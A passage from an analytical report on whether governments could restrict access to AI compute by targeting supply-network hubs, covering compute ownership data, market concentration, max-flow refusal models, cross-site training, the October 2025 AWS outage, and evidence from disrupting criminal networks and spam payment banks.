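A policy that starts by removing the biggest hubs needs a ranking, and the ranking depends on which relationships are counted. Across all the main kinds of relationship in the map, Google has the highest degree, with 1,345 edges, followed by Nvidia with 1,163 and Microsoft with 1,031. For edges about computing power alone, Nvidia has 451 and Google 114. A fourfold lead is consistent with a power law, since with an exponent of 2.07 the top node would be at least four times the size of the next in more than a fifth of cases.

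Cen and colleagues also used an algorithm to group companies into communities whose members have many links to one another, then counted each company's neighbours in other communities. In the chips and hardware part of the map, Nvidia has 165 such neighbours, AMD 48, and Microsoft and Google 46 each. Nvidia therefore connects parts of the industry that might otherwise have little contact. But some of its lead over AMD probably comes from the search, since Nvidia was one of the 36 starting points and AMD was not. The map also would not necessarily split into disconnected parts without Nvidia, because about 55 per cent of links in the whole network run between communities, and many of these don't involve Nvidia.

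The list changes again when the ranking accounts for the direction of supply. SpringRank, a method that treats each supply link as a spring pulling the supplier one level above its customer, ranks the chip manufacturer TSMC first, followed by the chip company Groq and three specialist data-centre and cloud firms, Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN. None of the five is among the 15 organisations with the highest degree. A company with a high score is near the start of the supply chain, but the rest of the industry doesn't necessarily depend on it. For example, GMI Cloud scores higher than Broadcom, a major chip supplier.

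These rankings all count relationships. The best source on who owns the chips is Epoch AI, which estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not yet final. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total, because it has many of its own TPU chips. Meta has about a tenth. However the rest of the hyperscalers' share is split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, these figures imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of roughly 1,200 to 1,500. Ownership of AI compute is therefore fairly concentrated, but below the US threshold for "highly concentrated".

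Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers use rather than ownership. It estimates, in H100 equivalents, how much compute five leading developers had in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Where the compute comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
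| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company discloses how it splits its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses. The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operational total at about 16 million, assuming that chips start operating three months after they are sold, and concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and openly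 available models. Most of the compute at a large cloud company may therefore be unrelated to frontier AI.

Frontier developers also differ from the small nodes in the simulations, whose loss hardly mattered. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about twice as much compute as CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned. The network is also too small for a fitted degree distribution to be useful, because the five developers and their main cloud suppliers come to nine companies if each lab is counted with its parent: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave.

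Their roles can also change. SpaceX's AI business owned most of the compute it used in 2025, but in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2.

### Concentration rises upstream of the cloud

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages of the AI supply chain on a single scale, using 2025 market data. Cloud providers are the least concentrated of the hardware stages for which the paper gives an HHI.

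| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | One firm, about 86% | Not given |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |

The paper has only an analyst's estimate of the leading firm's share of accelerators, the AI chips themselves, but a firm with 86 per cent of a market brings the HHI to at least 7,396 by itself. Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits on the chip. Akimitsu argues that buyers have few or no ready substitutes at these upstream steps, so a high HHI there reflects a real bottleneck rather than a badly defined market.

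The cloud figure is the weakest in the table here because it uses revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary business computing, as a stand-in for installed AI compute. Still, it is within the range of 1,200 to 1,500 implied by Epoch AI's ownership data, which come from chip sales. Two quite different methods therefore indicate that the owners and renters of compute are much less concentrated than the companies that make the chips.

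These scores are not comparable with the HHI of 0.054 from Cen and colleagues (540 on the 10,000-point scale). Akimitsu measures market shares within one stage, while Cen and colleagues measure each company's share of reported ties across all stages, including customers. A monopolist at one stage would barely affect their figure if it had few reported ties.

ASML is close to that case. It has no rival but sells its machines to only a handful of chipmakers, so a ranking by degree would miss it. Searching for a power law has the same problem, because a stage with one or three firms is extremely concentrated but has almost no degree distribution. If high concentration is the reason for targeting a company, the makers of chips and chipmaking equipment are more obvious choices than the cloud providers and other intermediaries in the hub argument.

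### Distributors and server makers

The data on distributors and server makers are poor. Akimitsu's comparison has no row for them. In the map by Cen and colleagues, Dell is in the same community as Nvidia, Intel and Cisco, but it was not one of the 36 starting points, so the map probably misses many of Dell's customers.

Epoch AI's ownership estimates largely skip this stage. *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Epoch AI then assigns Nvidia's chips to their final owners using Nvidia's statements about its largest customer groups, analysts' estimates and the hyperscalers' spending. This method is reasonable for estimating who owns the chips, but it does not show which distributor or server maker handled them. It also does not account for the time chips spend with those firms, so a chip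 can appear in a hyperscaler's total before it has left the assembler.

The estimates are also less precise for smaller buyers, which lack public accounts like the hyperscalers'. The hyperscalers own about 60 per cent of Nvidia compute but 71 per cent of all AI compute, because Google and Amazon also have chips of their own design. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not track individually, and Epoch knows of no full breakdown. Neoclouds may own most of that quarter. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Such a gap is consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution, but with only a few dozen firms, it could equally be the result of one company growing unusually fast.

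Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents of Nvidia compute reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Most of it appears to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia, whose market shares and customers are largely undocumented. A government that chose its enforcement targets from the available rankings of hubs would probably miss these companies.

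## What does losing a hub do to a customer's access to compute?

The simulations of hub removal measured whether nodes stay connected, not how much compute a developer can still get after losing its main cloud provider. That amount depends on the remaining suppliers' capacity and how well they can replace the lost provider.

Suppliers are only partly interchangeable. A developer can move a job fairly easily between two clouds that rent out Nvidia chips, but it has to adapt its software for the job to run well on Google's TPUs.

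### Maximum flow and the smallest cut

Maximum flow, a tool from operations research, suits this problem better. Each node in a supply network has a capacity, and the maximum flow is the largest amount that can reach the user at once without any node exceeding its capacity. A cut is a set of nodes such that every route to the user passes through at least one of them, and its capacity is the total capacity of those nodes. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. In a chain of separate stages, this means that the stage with the least capacity sets the limit.

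Suppose one chip designer can supply 40 units of compute a year, two server makers can handle 30 each, and ten clouds can install 10 each. The three stages have capacities of 40, 60 and 100 units, so users get 40. If three clouds drop out, users still get 40, because the other seven can install 70. If one server maker drops out instead, users' supply falls by only 10, to 30. The designer is the bottleneck, even though it has only two links and a server maker that sells to every cloud has eleven.

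A government that wants to cut off one user needs the smallest set of nodes whose refusal pushes the flow below what the user needs. Finding that set can be very hard in a large network, but it is easy when every provider can sell directly to the user, because the largest providers should refuse first. Let *C* be the total capacity, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on the providers' capacities from largest to smallest, and *D* the number of units the user needs. If the user can spread its work over any number of providers, the number of refusals needed is the smallest *r* for which

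*C* − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ᵣ) < *D*

A customer who needs all *D* units in one place is cut off only if every provider with at least *D* units refuses to supply them. Providers with fewer units make no difference.

### An invented market of 34 providers

The numbers in this example are invented. Five large providers hold 25, 16, 12, 10 and 8 units of compute, and 29 small ones hold 1 each, for a total of 100. The large providers' combined 71 per cent matches the hyperscalers' estimated share of real AI compute. For now, we assume that all 100 units are free and that any provider could serve the customer.

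A customer that needs 3 units and can split them between providers hardly depends on the hubs. If all five large providers refuse, the small ones still have 29 units. The customer falls short only when another 27 providers refuse, which leaves 2 units and brings the total to 32 of the 34 providers.

A customer that needs 15 units in one place is in a much weaker position, because only the two largest providers can serve it. If both refuse, the other 32 providers cannot supply it, even though they have 59 units between them. If the customer could combine units from separate sites, all five large providers and 15 small ones would have to refuse to stop it, leaving only 14 units available.

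| Units needed | Refusals needed if the units must be in one place | Refusals needed if the customer can pool sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 15 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 |
| 30 | No provider is large enough | 5 |
| 60 | No provider is large enough | 2 |
| 80 | No provider is large enough | 1 |

Every customer in the table faces the same 34 providers, with the same sizes and links, yet the number of refusals ranges from 1 to 32. The degree distribution can't explain that range because it is the same for every customer. Whether a provider is a chokepoint here depends on how much compute the customer needs and whether the customer can divide that demand.

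Concentration is not a reliable guide either, because a more concentrated market can protect one kind of customer and expose another. The invented market has an HHI of 1,218, while a market of four providers with 25 units each would score 2,500. In the more concentrated market, all four providers would have to refuse a customer that needs 15 units in one place before it lost access, up from two in the invented market. For a customer that can pool 15 units across providers, the number that would have to refuse would fall from 20 to 4.

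Real providers have already rented out most of their compute, which limits how many customers they can take on when another provider closes. If every provider in the example has rented out 90 per cent of its capacity and the largest shuts down, its customers lose 22.5 units while the remaining providers have only 7.5 to spare, so 15 units of demand go unmet. If instead the largest provider turns away a single customer that rents 3 units, that customer can rent them from the other providers, unless they refuse it too.

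### How much compute must be in one place?

Training has traditionally needed one site because the chips work in step. Each chip processes a slice of the data, shares its result with the others and waits until they have all updated the model. If any part is slow, the rest sit idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Conventional large-scale training relies on very fast links in a known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator (*Agora*, 2026). A customer combining capacity from many small providers could not count on any of these.

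Some frontier models were trained at a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example, and OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. That campus had about 255,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Each such site holds a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the total at about 15.7 million H100 equivalents and the largest data centres at about 300,000 each, or just under 2 per cent. OpenAI used about 11 per cent of the total at the time. If one unit in the invented market stands for 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, OpenAI needed about 11 units in total, but no single job could have used more than about 2 at one site. Frontier training is therefore better modelled by a customer that needs 3 units in one place than by one that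 needs 15, and it takes five refusals to stop the customer that needs 3.

In practice the number might be higher or lower. SpaceX, which is not one of the five hyperscalers, rents a site of about 300,000 H100 equivalents to Anthropic, so at least one other company can host a job of that size. But the number could be lower because a provider's total chip count is a poor guide to the size of its largest site. A company with a quarter of the world's chips might have them spread across twenty campuses, and other customers may have booked the largest one for years.

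The amount of compute developers want in one place is also rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A developer training at the scale of an older model needs much less. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. One such run would therefore need about a seventieth of the site's capacity, which many more providers could supply.

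### Linking one company's sites

Developers have started training single models across several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of 8,960 chips that were spread over multiple data centres and updated the model in step, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example. In November 2025 Microsoft used dedicated optical fibre to connect its new data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) attributes this to the largest training jobs outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

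Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether this could go much further, using a hypothetical training run that draws 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The model has 72 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in batches of 1.1 billion. This requires about 1.8 million updates, so a 100-day run allows just under five seconds for each. To avoid lengthening the run by more than 5 per cent, the sites must exchange their results within a quarter of a second at each update.

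Distance is a minor problem, since a signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the network's 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Data volume is a bigger problem, because each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. It still expected companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because linked sites have more points of failure and need more complicated engineering and more permits.

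These projects all pool the sites of one company, or sites that one company has planned as a system. In the invented market, they would help a provider with 25 units on several campuses offer them as if they were in one place, but they would not help a customer refused by that provider to combine 15 small providers instead. OpenAI has some protection of a different kind, since it trains frontier models both on Oracle's cloud at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centres. If one of those providers refused it, the other could take over a job, provided it had enough free capacity for the whole job.

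### Pooling sites that belong to different companies

A customer that lost the large providers would have to train over ordinary network connections, which are far too slow for chips to share every update. The main way round this is a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each of *M* sites trains its own copy of the model on its own data for *H* steps before it contacts the others. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters at the last exchange and *θ*ₘ for site *m*'s version now, the sites compute the average change

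Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)

and use it to update the shared model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send about 500 times less data, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss of quality.

In the original method, every site still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that requirement. A central synchroniser collects updates from a minimum number of sites and leaves out any that are late or offline, which can rejoin later. In a simulation of hardware failures across 2.4 million chips, the system spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work when all the chips formed one group and 86 per cent when they formed 16 independent groups. The method is designed for hardware failures, but it would also let a run continue if one provider withdrew its chips partway through.

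*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a real test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing links between data centres can roughly provide. In other experiments, the team mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run without losing accuracy, so the sites no longer need identical hardware. But Google owned all the hardware, and Microsoft describes the largest training jobs as having trillions of parameters, at least eighty times as many as the model in Google's test.

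Independent owners have pooled their machines only at much smaller scales. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a training run across three public supercomputers, LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. They shared no files or network, and each could join late or leave. The researchers had the same problem as a customer refused by large providers, because no single facility would allocate them enough time to train a language model. Their test model had 0.6 billion parameters.

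By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would hold, because the networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips. It considered bandwidth a smaller obstacle.

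Pooling also wastes some compute. Epoch AI cites results in which splitting training across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites divides it by 1.5 again, *n* equal sites do the work of only *n*/1.5^(log₈ *n*) sites. In the invented market, the 29 small providers together would then do the work of about 15 units in one place. The customer that needs 15 units could just manage after all five large providers had refused, but one more refusal from a small provider would stop it. Blocking the customer would therefore take 6 refusals instead of 20. This extrapolates well beyond the measurements, but it shows how much the number of refusals needed depends on pooling being efficient.

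Much of a developer's work is easier to divide than this. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, many copies of a model attempt problems separately, and only the scored attempts have to come back to one place. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, using more than 800 separate machines or clusters. Generating artificial training data and answering users' requests are just as easy to divide. If a refusal stops a developer from training its next large model, the developer may therefore still be able to improve and sell its current one.

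### Suppliers without a substitute

Pooling can help only where one supplier's product can replace another's. One cloud can at least partly replace another, but extra electricity or memory cannot replace missing processors. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) built this distinction into a model of an entire economy and measured what happens when each firm in it fails.

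They started from Hungarian value-added tax records for 2017, which show who sold to whom and for how much. The resulting network has 91,595 firms, with an arrow from supplier to buyer wherever at least two sales took place. The researchers then assumed that physical producers cannot do without physical inputs. A firm's output from such inputs follows a rule of the form

output = min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …)

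where *x* is the amount of each input available and *a* the amount needed for one unit of output. A tyre maker with half its usual rubber can make half as many tyres, however much steel it has. Services such as consulting reduce output only gradually when they are missing.

A simulation removed each firm in turn and followed the losses downstream to customers short of inputs and upstream to suppliers short of orders. A firm's economic systemic risk index is the share of the network's total output that disappears if nobody replaces the firm's supply and demand. The index was about 23 per cent for 32 firms, which made up 0.035 per cent of the firms in the network. Only 165 firms scored above 1 per cent.

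Larger firms tended to have larger effects across most of the economy, but size did not identify the 32 riskiest firms, whose trading volumes varied by a factor of up to 10,000. About two thirds of the 32 form a core in which each firm depends critically on others, so the failure of one brings down the rest. The others are mostly small firms that supply the core with essential products. They are important only because of their customers, and Diem and colleagues point out that a second supplier of the same product would remove much of that importance. A ranking by size would miss these small suppliers, much as a ranking by degree misses ASML.

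Which firms are riskiest also changes quickly. Only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were still in that group a year later, so a government that drew up a list of critical suppliers would have to revise it often.

Much of this result depends on the assumption about substitutes. The group of extremely risky firms disappeared when the researchers let firms replace any missing input with others, and grew to 66 firms with an effect of about 42 per cent each when every input was essential. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) found a similar group of 65 firms, each affecting about 21 per cent of output, but it used the same index and so shares its assumptions. Neither study modelled how competition might restructure the network after a firm failed.

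The Hungarian model also treats services as inputs that buyers can do without in the short term, which is wrong for a developer that rents all its compute. Cloud computing is a service under the standard industry classification, so the model could hardly have identified a cloud provider as critical. The study is therefore better evidence about makers of chips, memory and server parts than about cloud providers.

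### Can the loss of one provider overload the others?

Losing a supplier might do more damage if its customers then overwhelm the remaining suppliers. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) simulates this process. In its model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, and a node's load *L* is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node has a capacity of (1 + *α*)*L*, where *α* is its spare margin. When a node disappears, traffic takes new routes. Any node pushed beyond its capacity also fails, which reroutes traffic again.

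In a scale-free network of about 5,000 nodes with 20 per cent spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disabled or disconnected more than 3,000 others. One removal can therefore do damage that took 1,800 removals in the experiments of 2000, which ignored capacity. No such cascades occurred in networks where every node had three links, even with 5 per cent spare capacity.

In the power grid of the western United States, removing a station with a very high load could cut the largest connected part of the grid to less than half its size, even when every station could carry twice its normal load. Removing a station with very many links did not set off large cascades.

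The model suits power stations better than cloud companies. When an overloaded station shuts down, other stations must take on its load at once. A cloud provider with too many customers keeps serving those it has and turns new ones away, makes them wait or raises its prices. Losing a large provider would therefore probably cause a shortage, as in the invented market, without making the other providers fail one after another. Cascades like Motter and Lai's are more likely inside a provider, where one piece of software can overload another.

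### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Such a cascade disrupted many services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, in October 2025. The outage affected Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 p.m. the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to two automatic programs that interfered with each other and deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely.

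Most of the outage came from overload after the original fault. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but by then the system that manages AWS's servers had lost its record of which ones were available. It tried to re-register so many at once that the attempts expired before it could complete them, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse". Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and customers could not start new servers normally until the afternoon.

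The outage disrupted services far beyond Virginia. Goodin (2025), in *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, cites more than 17 million reports of problems with services from 3,500 organisations, with Snapchat and Roblox among the most affected. He says the outage lasted 15 hours and 32 minutes, an hour longer than AWS's own times imply. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging service Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had trouble.

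The outage affected customers differently depending on what they already had in place. Servers that were running before the fault stayed healthy, so a training job that needed nothing else from AWS could have continued. A developer trying to start one that morning would have had to wait. Customers that kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although the ones in Virginia fell out of date. AWS does not say how many customers had such copies. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage prompted a debate about spreading work over several regions or leaving the public cloud.

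The outage is a limited test of removing a hub. It hit one region of one company, and customers knew that service would return, so few had reason to make a costly move to a competitor. It does show how quickly an outage can harm organisations that have no alternative ready, and that an apparent alternative may depend on the same hub. For example, a defect made Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, check one common type of login in Northern Virginia, so users could not run queries with that type of login in any AWS region for about an hour and a half.

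## What happens when hubs are removed from networks that adapt?

During the AWS outage, most customers waited for the service to come back. If a supplier disappears permanently, its customers will look for another one, and the deletion experiments of 2000 did not model that search. Police forces and payment companies have removed central actors from real networks, and in a few cases researchers measured what happened next.

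The results depend largely on replacement time, or how long the users of a removed node take to restore their supply by another route. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a Brazilian police intelligence network, relates this to the static simulations using *τ*, the characteristic time a network takes to settle into a new state after an attack. If the police can strike again before *τ* has passed, they can treat the network as static, and the deletion experiments are a reasonable guide. If they take longer, the network will have changed before the next strike.

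### Drug networks after seizures and arrests

Between 1994 and 1996, police forces led from Montreal investigated a group of hashish and cocaine importers. They seized 11 consignments but arrested nobody until the end. *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (2021) puts the final network at 110 people. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, used intercepted communications to trace how the network changed. It became less centralised under pressure, and different people became critical at different times, so an initial list of hubs would have gone out of date. Morselli and Petit also suggest that this flexibility, which researchers usually count as a strength, may have made the network's eventual collapse worse. But the police seized goods and left the people in place, which is closer to cutting off a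 cloud provider's supply of chips than to closing the provider.

An Italian case comes closer to the removal of a hub. Berlusconi (2021), in *Come at the king, you best not miss*, studied a group that smuggled cocaine and hashish from Spain to Italy. One trafficker, whom she calls N3, had the most links and the highest betweenness, and his transport company's lorries often carried the drugs. Two anti-mafia offices were watching him, and a miscommunication led to his arrest in June 2009 while one of them was still investigating the group. The police therefore kept recording the network for another year without its main hub.

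| Period | Days | People observed | Average links per person | Consignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the arrest | 217 | 63 | 4.63 | 10 |
| First period after | 197 | 68 | 3.24 | 1 |
| Second period after | 197 | 55 | 3.31 | 3 |

The number of people in the group hardly changed at first, but consignments per day fell by almost 90 per cent and then recovered to about a third of their earlier rate. The remaining members had lost the lorries and a group of Romanian suppliers, so they kept their other contacts in Spain and moved the drugs by car. They stopped only when the police arrested most of them in July 2010. A measure of connectivity would not have captured most of this loss, because the group still functioned as a network.

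The arrest may not explain the whole decline. Police had seized half of the earlier consignments, which cost the group money, and Berlusconi cannot rule out that some new members and shipments escaped surveillance.

Simulations have produced more pessimistic results for the police. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises a well-known 2014 study by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, who combined four years of Dutch police intelligence with arrest records to map a cannabis-growing network. The map included people's roles in the "value chain", such as coordinators, owners of shops that sell growing equipment, and specialists who tamper with the electricity supply. The researchers then simulated five ways of removing people. Two targeted the well-connected or influential, two targeted those with valuable skills or roles, and one chose people at random. After each removal,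 the simulation repaired the network using one of three rules.

None of the five strategies disrupted the network, and in some cases it became more efficient. According to the summary, the original network was inefficient, and its members had no reason to change it until the removals forced them to reorganise. Duijn and colleagues still saw a use for sustained pressure, because a more efficient network is easier for the police to see. They also found that intervention works better against a recently formed network.

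That study simulated the removals and repairs using real data. The Italian group behaved differently, becoming sparser and more cautious after N3's arrest. Berlusconi suggests that simulations may underestimate how hard it is to recruit replacements when members need to trust one another.

In *The Paradox of Intervention*, van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) fitted a model to Dutch police data from 2006 to 2023, in which people could form new links only with their contacts and their contacts' contacts. Arresting people with high betweenness reduced crime more than the other arrest strategies did, but the effect was temporary. *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, which simulated a network based on a street gang, likewise reports that removing the most central and highest-ranking members had the largest immediate effect, and that the networks became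 more compact as they recovered.

Authorities also don't always reach the hubs. Da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, compared removal strategies with the arrests Brazilian police made in a dark-web ring sharing child abuse material. The arrests affected connectivity about as much as random removal would have. Breaking up the ring's core would have required removing about 60 per cent of its members.

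### Online markets that close

Dark-web markets, where buyers and sellers trade illegal goods anonymously, recover much faster than the Italian smugglers did. Police closed Silk Road, one of the earliest, and several others replaced it within months. Few of these markets survive for more than a year, but *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) reports that most research finds the number of markets, sellers and transactions recovers fairly quickly after police action.

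Bitcoin payment records show how trade shifted after 24 unexpected closures of darknet markets between 2011 and 2019, some of which followed police raids while others were scams by the markets' own operators. Trading volumes fell only temporarily. Users moved quickly to markets that were already open, especially the one with the most trade, so removing one hub helped the next one grow. The users who moved were more active on average than those who did not.

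Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated ways to disrupt one such market, using data on 16,847 drug sales among 7,295 users. Removing the structurally most important users worked when the authorities could do it on a large scale. When they could reach only a small part of the network, they deterred more trade by removing many weakly connected users or by flooding the market with misleading signals. This is close to the opposite of the hub argument, in which a few removals have a large effect.

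Large compute users would probably move more slowly than the recovery of dark-web markets suggests, because a cloud provider needs spare chips to take on a competitor's customers, whereas a website can take on thousands of extra traders at little cost.

### Banks and spam-advertised goods

The best evidence for acting on intermediaries comes from the trade in medicines, counterfeit software and fake luxury goods advertised by spam email. When a customer pays by card, the money passes from the customer's bank through a card network such as Visa to the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. A spam merchant therefore needs an acquiring bank as well as a web address and a server.

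Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the weakest of these links. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, grouped the sites by the sales organisation behind them, and placed orders. They obtained records identifying the acquiring bank for 76 purchases. These covered only 13 banks, three of which served the merchants behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. That figure is a share of spam volume, not of sales or revenue.

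Domain registration and web hosting were concentrated too. The difference was in how easily merchants could replace them.

| Resource | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| Hosting | 100 server addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam | Thousands of providers, with prices from about $30 a month |
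| Card payments | Three banks served the merchants behind more than 95% of the spam | At least five days and often weeks, plus set-up fees |

Losing an account also cost merchants money they had already earned. Banks that accepted high-risk merchants commonly held back 10 per cent of revenue for three to six months, and a merchant accused of a crime could lose all of it.

Even so, the loss of the biggest banks did not stop the trade. Most of the pharmacy organisations had used two banks in 2010, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan and DnB Nord Banka in Latvia. DnB Nord closed nearly all their accounts in February 2011, and the largest merchants left Azerigazbank at about the same time, many of them for another bank in Baku. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), by several of the same researchers, followed 40 pharmacy and software organisations for two years and found that they used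 30 acquiring banks in all.

From late 2011, brand owners targeted individual merchant accounts by buying counterfeit goods from the merchants and reporting the sales to the card networks. The networks identified the acquiring bank behind each sale and told it to act or face fines. All but a handful of the accounts disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

McCoy and colleagues then recorded what happened the next time someone tried to buy from the same organisation. They compared accounts that had received complaints with accounts that went out of use without a complaint.

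| Next purchase | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove pharmacy merchants to other banks but didn't make them more likely to stop selling. Software merchants were more likely to stop, but the 38 per cent represents just six accounts. The merchants' own statements are better evidence that the software campaign had an effect. One organisation announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and someone on an underground forum wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM was the trade's label for this software).

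The two campaigns differed mainly in persistence. A single software manufacturer complained about every organisation selling its products, and then about each new account those sellers opened, so a bank that accepted one of them could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints against pharmacies were less complete, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable. The software campaign was also lucky, because a Baltic banking crisis hit one of the merchants' few banks at the same time.

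The merchants adapted in ways that reduced their sales. Some demanded identity documents to screen out investigators, and one advertiser said that only about a tenth of its orders now went through. Others disguised what they were selling and risked being shut down by any bank that noticed. Two software organisations kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining manufacturer's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about it. The data end in mid-2012, so they cover only months of disruption.

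The banks in this campaign stayed in business and closed particular accounts, so the card networks had turned them into gatekeepers. The simulations, by contrast, remove hubs from the network.

### Why the software campaign worked

Few of the thousands of banks would knowingly take high-risk merchants. New accounts were slow and costly to open, but an investigator could expose one with a purchase of a few tens of dollars. The card networks also had contractual power over the banks and could even stop them from serving merchants at all.

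A simple calculation shows how replacement time and detection work together. Suppose a merchant uses one supplier at a time, takes *τ* days to find each new one and keeps it for *d* days before the authorities find it and close it. The merchant is then without supply for this share of the time:

*τ*/(*τ* + *d*)

If a bank account lasts 30 days and takes three weeks to replace, the merchant cannot take payments about 41 per cent of the time. If the authorities need six months to find and close each account, that share drops to about 10 per cent. A web address that lasts 30 days and takes ten minutes to replace is unavailable only about 0.02 per cent of the time, so even relentless closures would have almost no effect.

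The formula assumes that the merchant has no backup. One pharmacy organisation that McCoy and colleagues tracked used a single account at a time, and the researchers' orders failed while it was changing accounts. Another used four banks over the same few months, so losing one would not necessarily have interrupted its sales.

These cases suggest four conditions for a lasting effect: few substitutes, slow replacement, replacements that the authorities can see, and cooperation from an upstream party with power over the intermediary. Nobody appears to have made comparable measurements for compute, so the entries below are judgements based on the market's structure.

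| Condition | Hyperscaler | Small cloud firm | Chip distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
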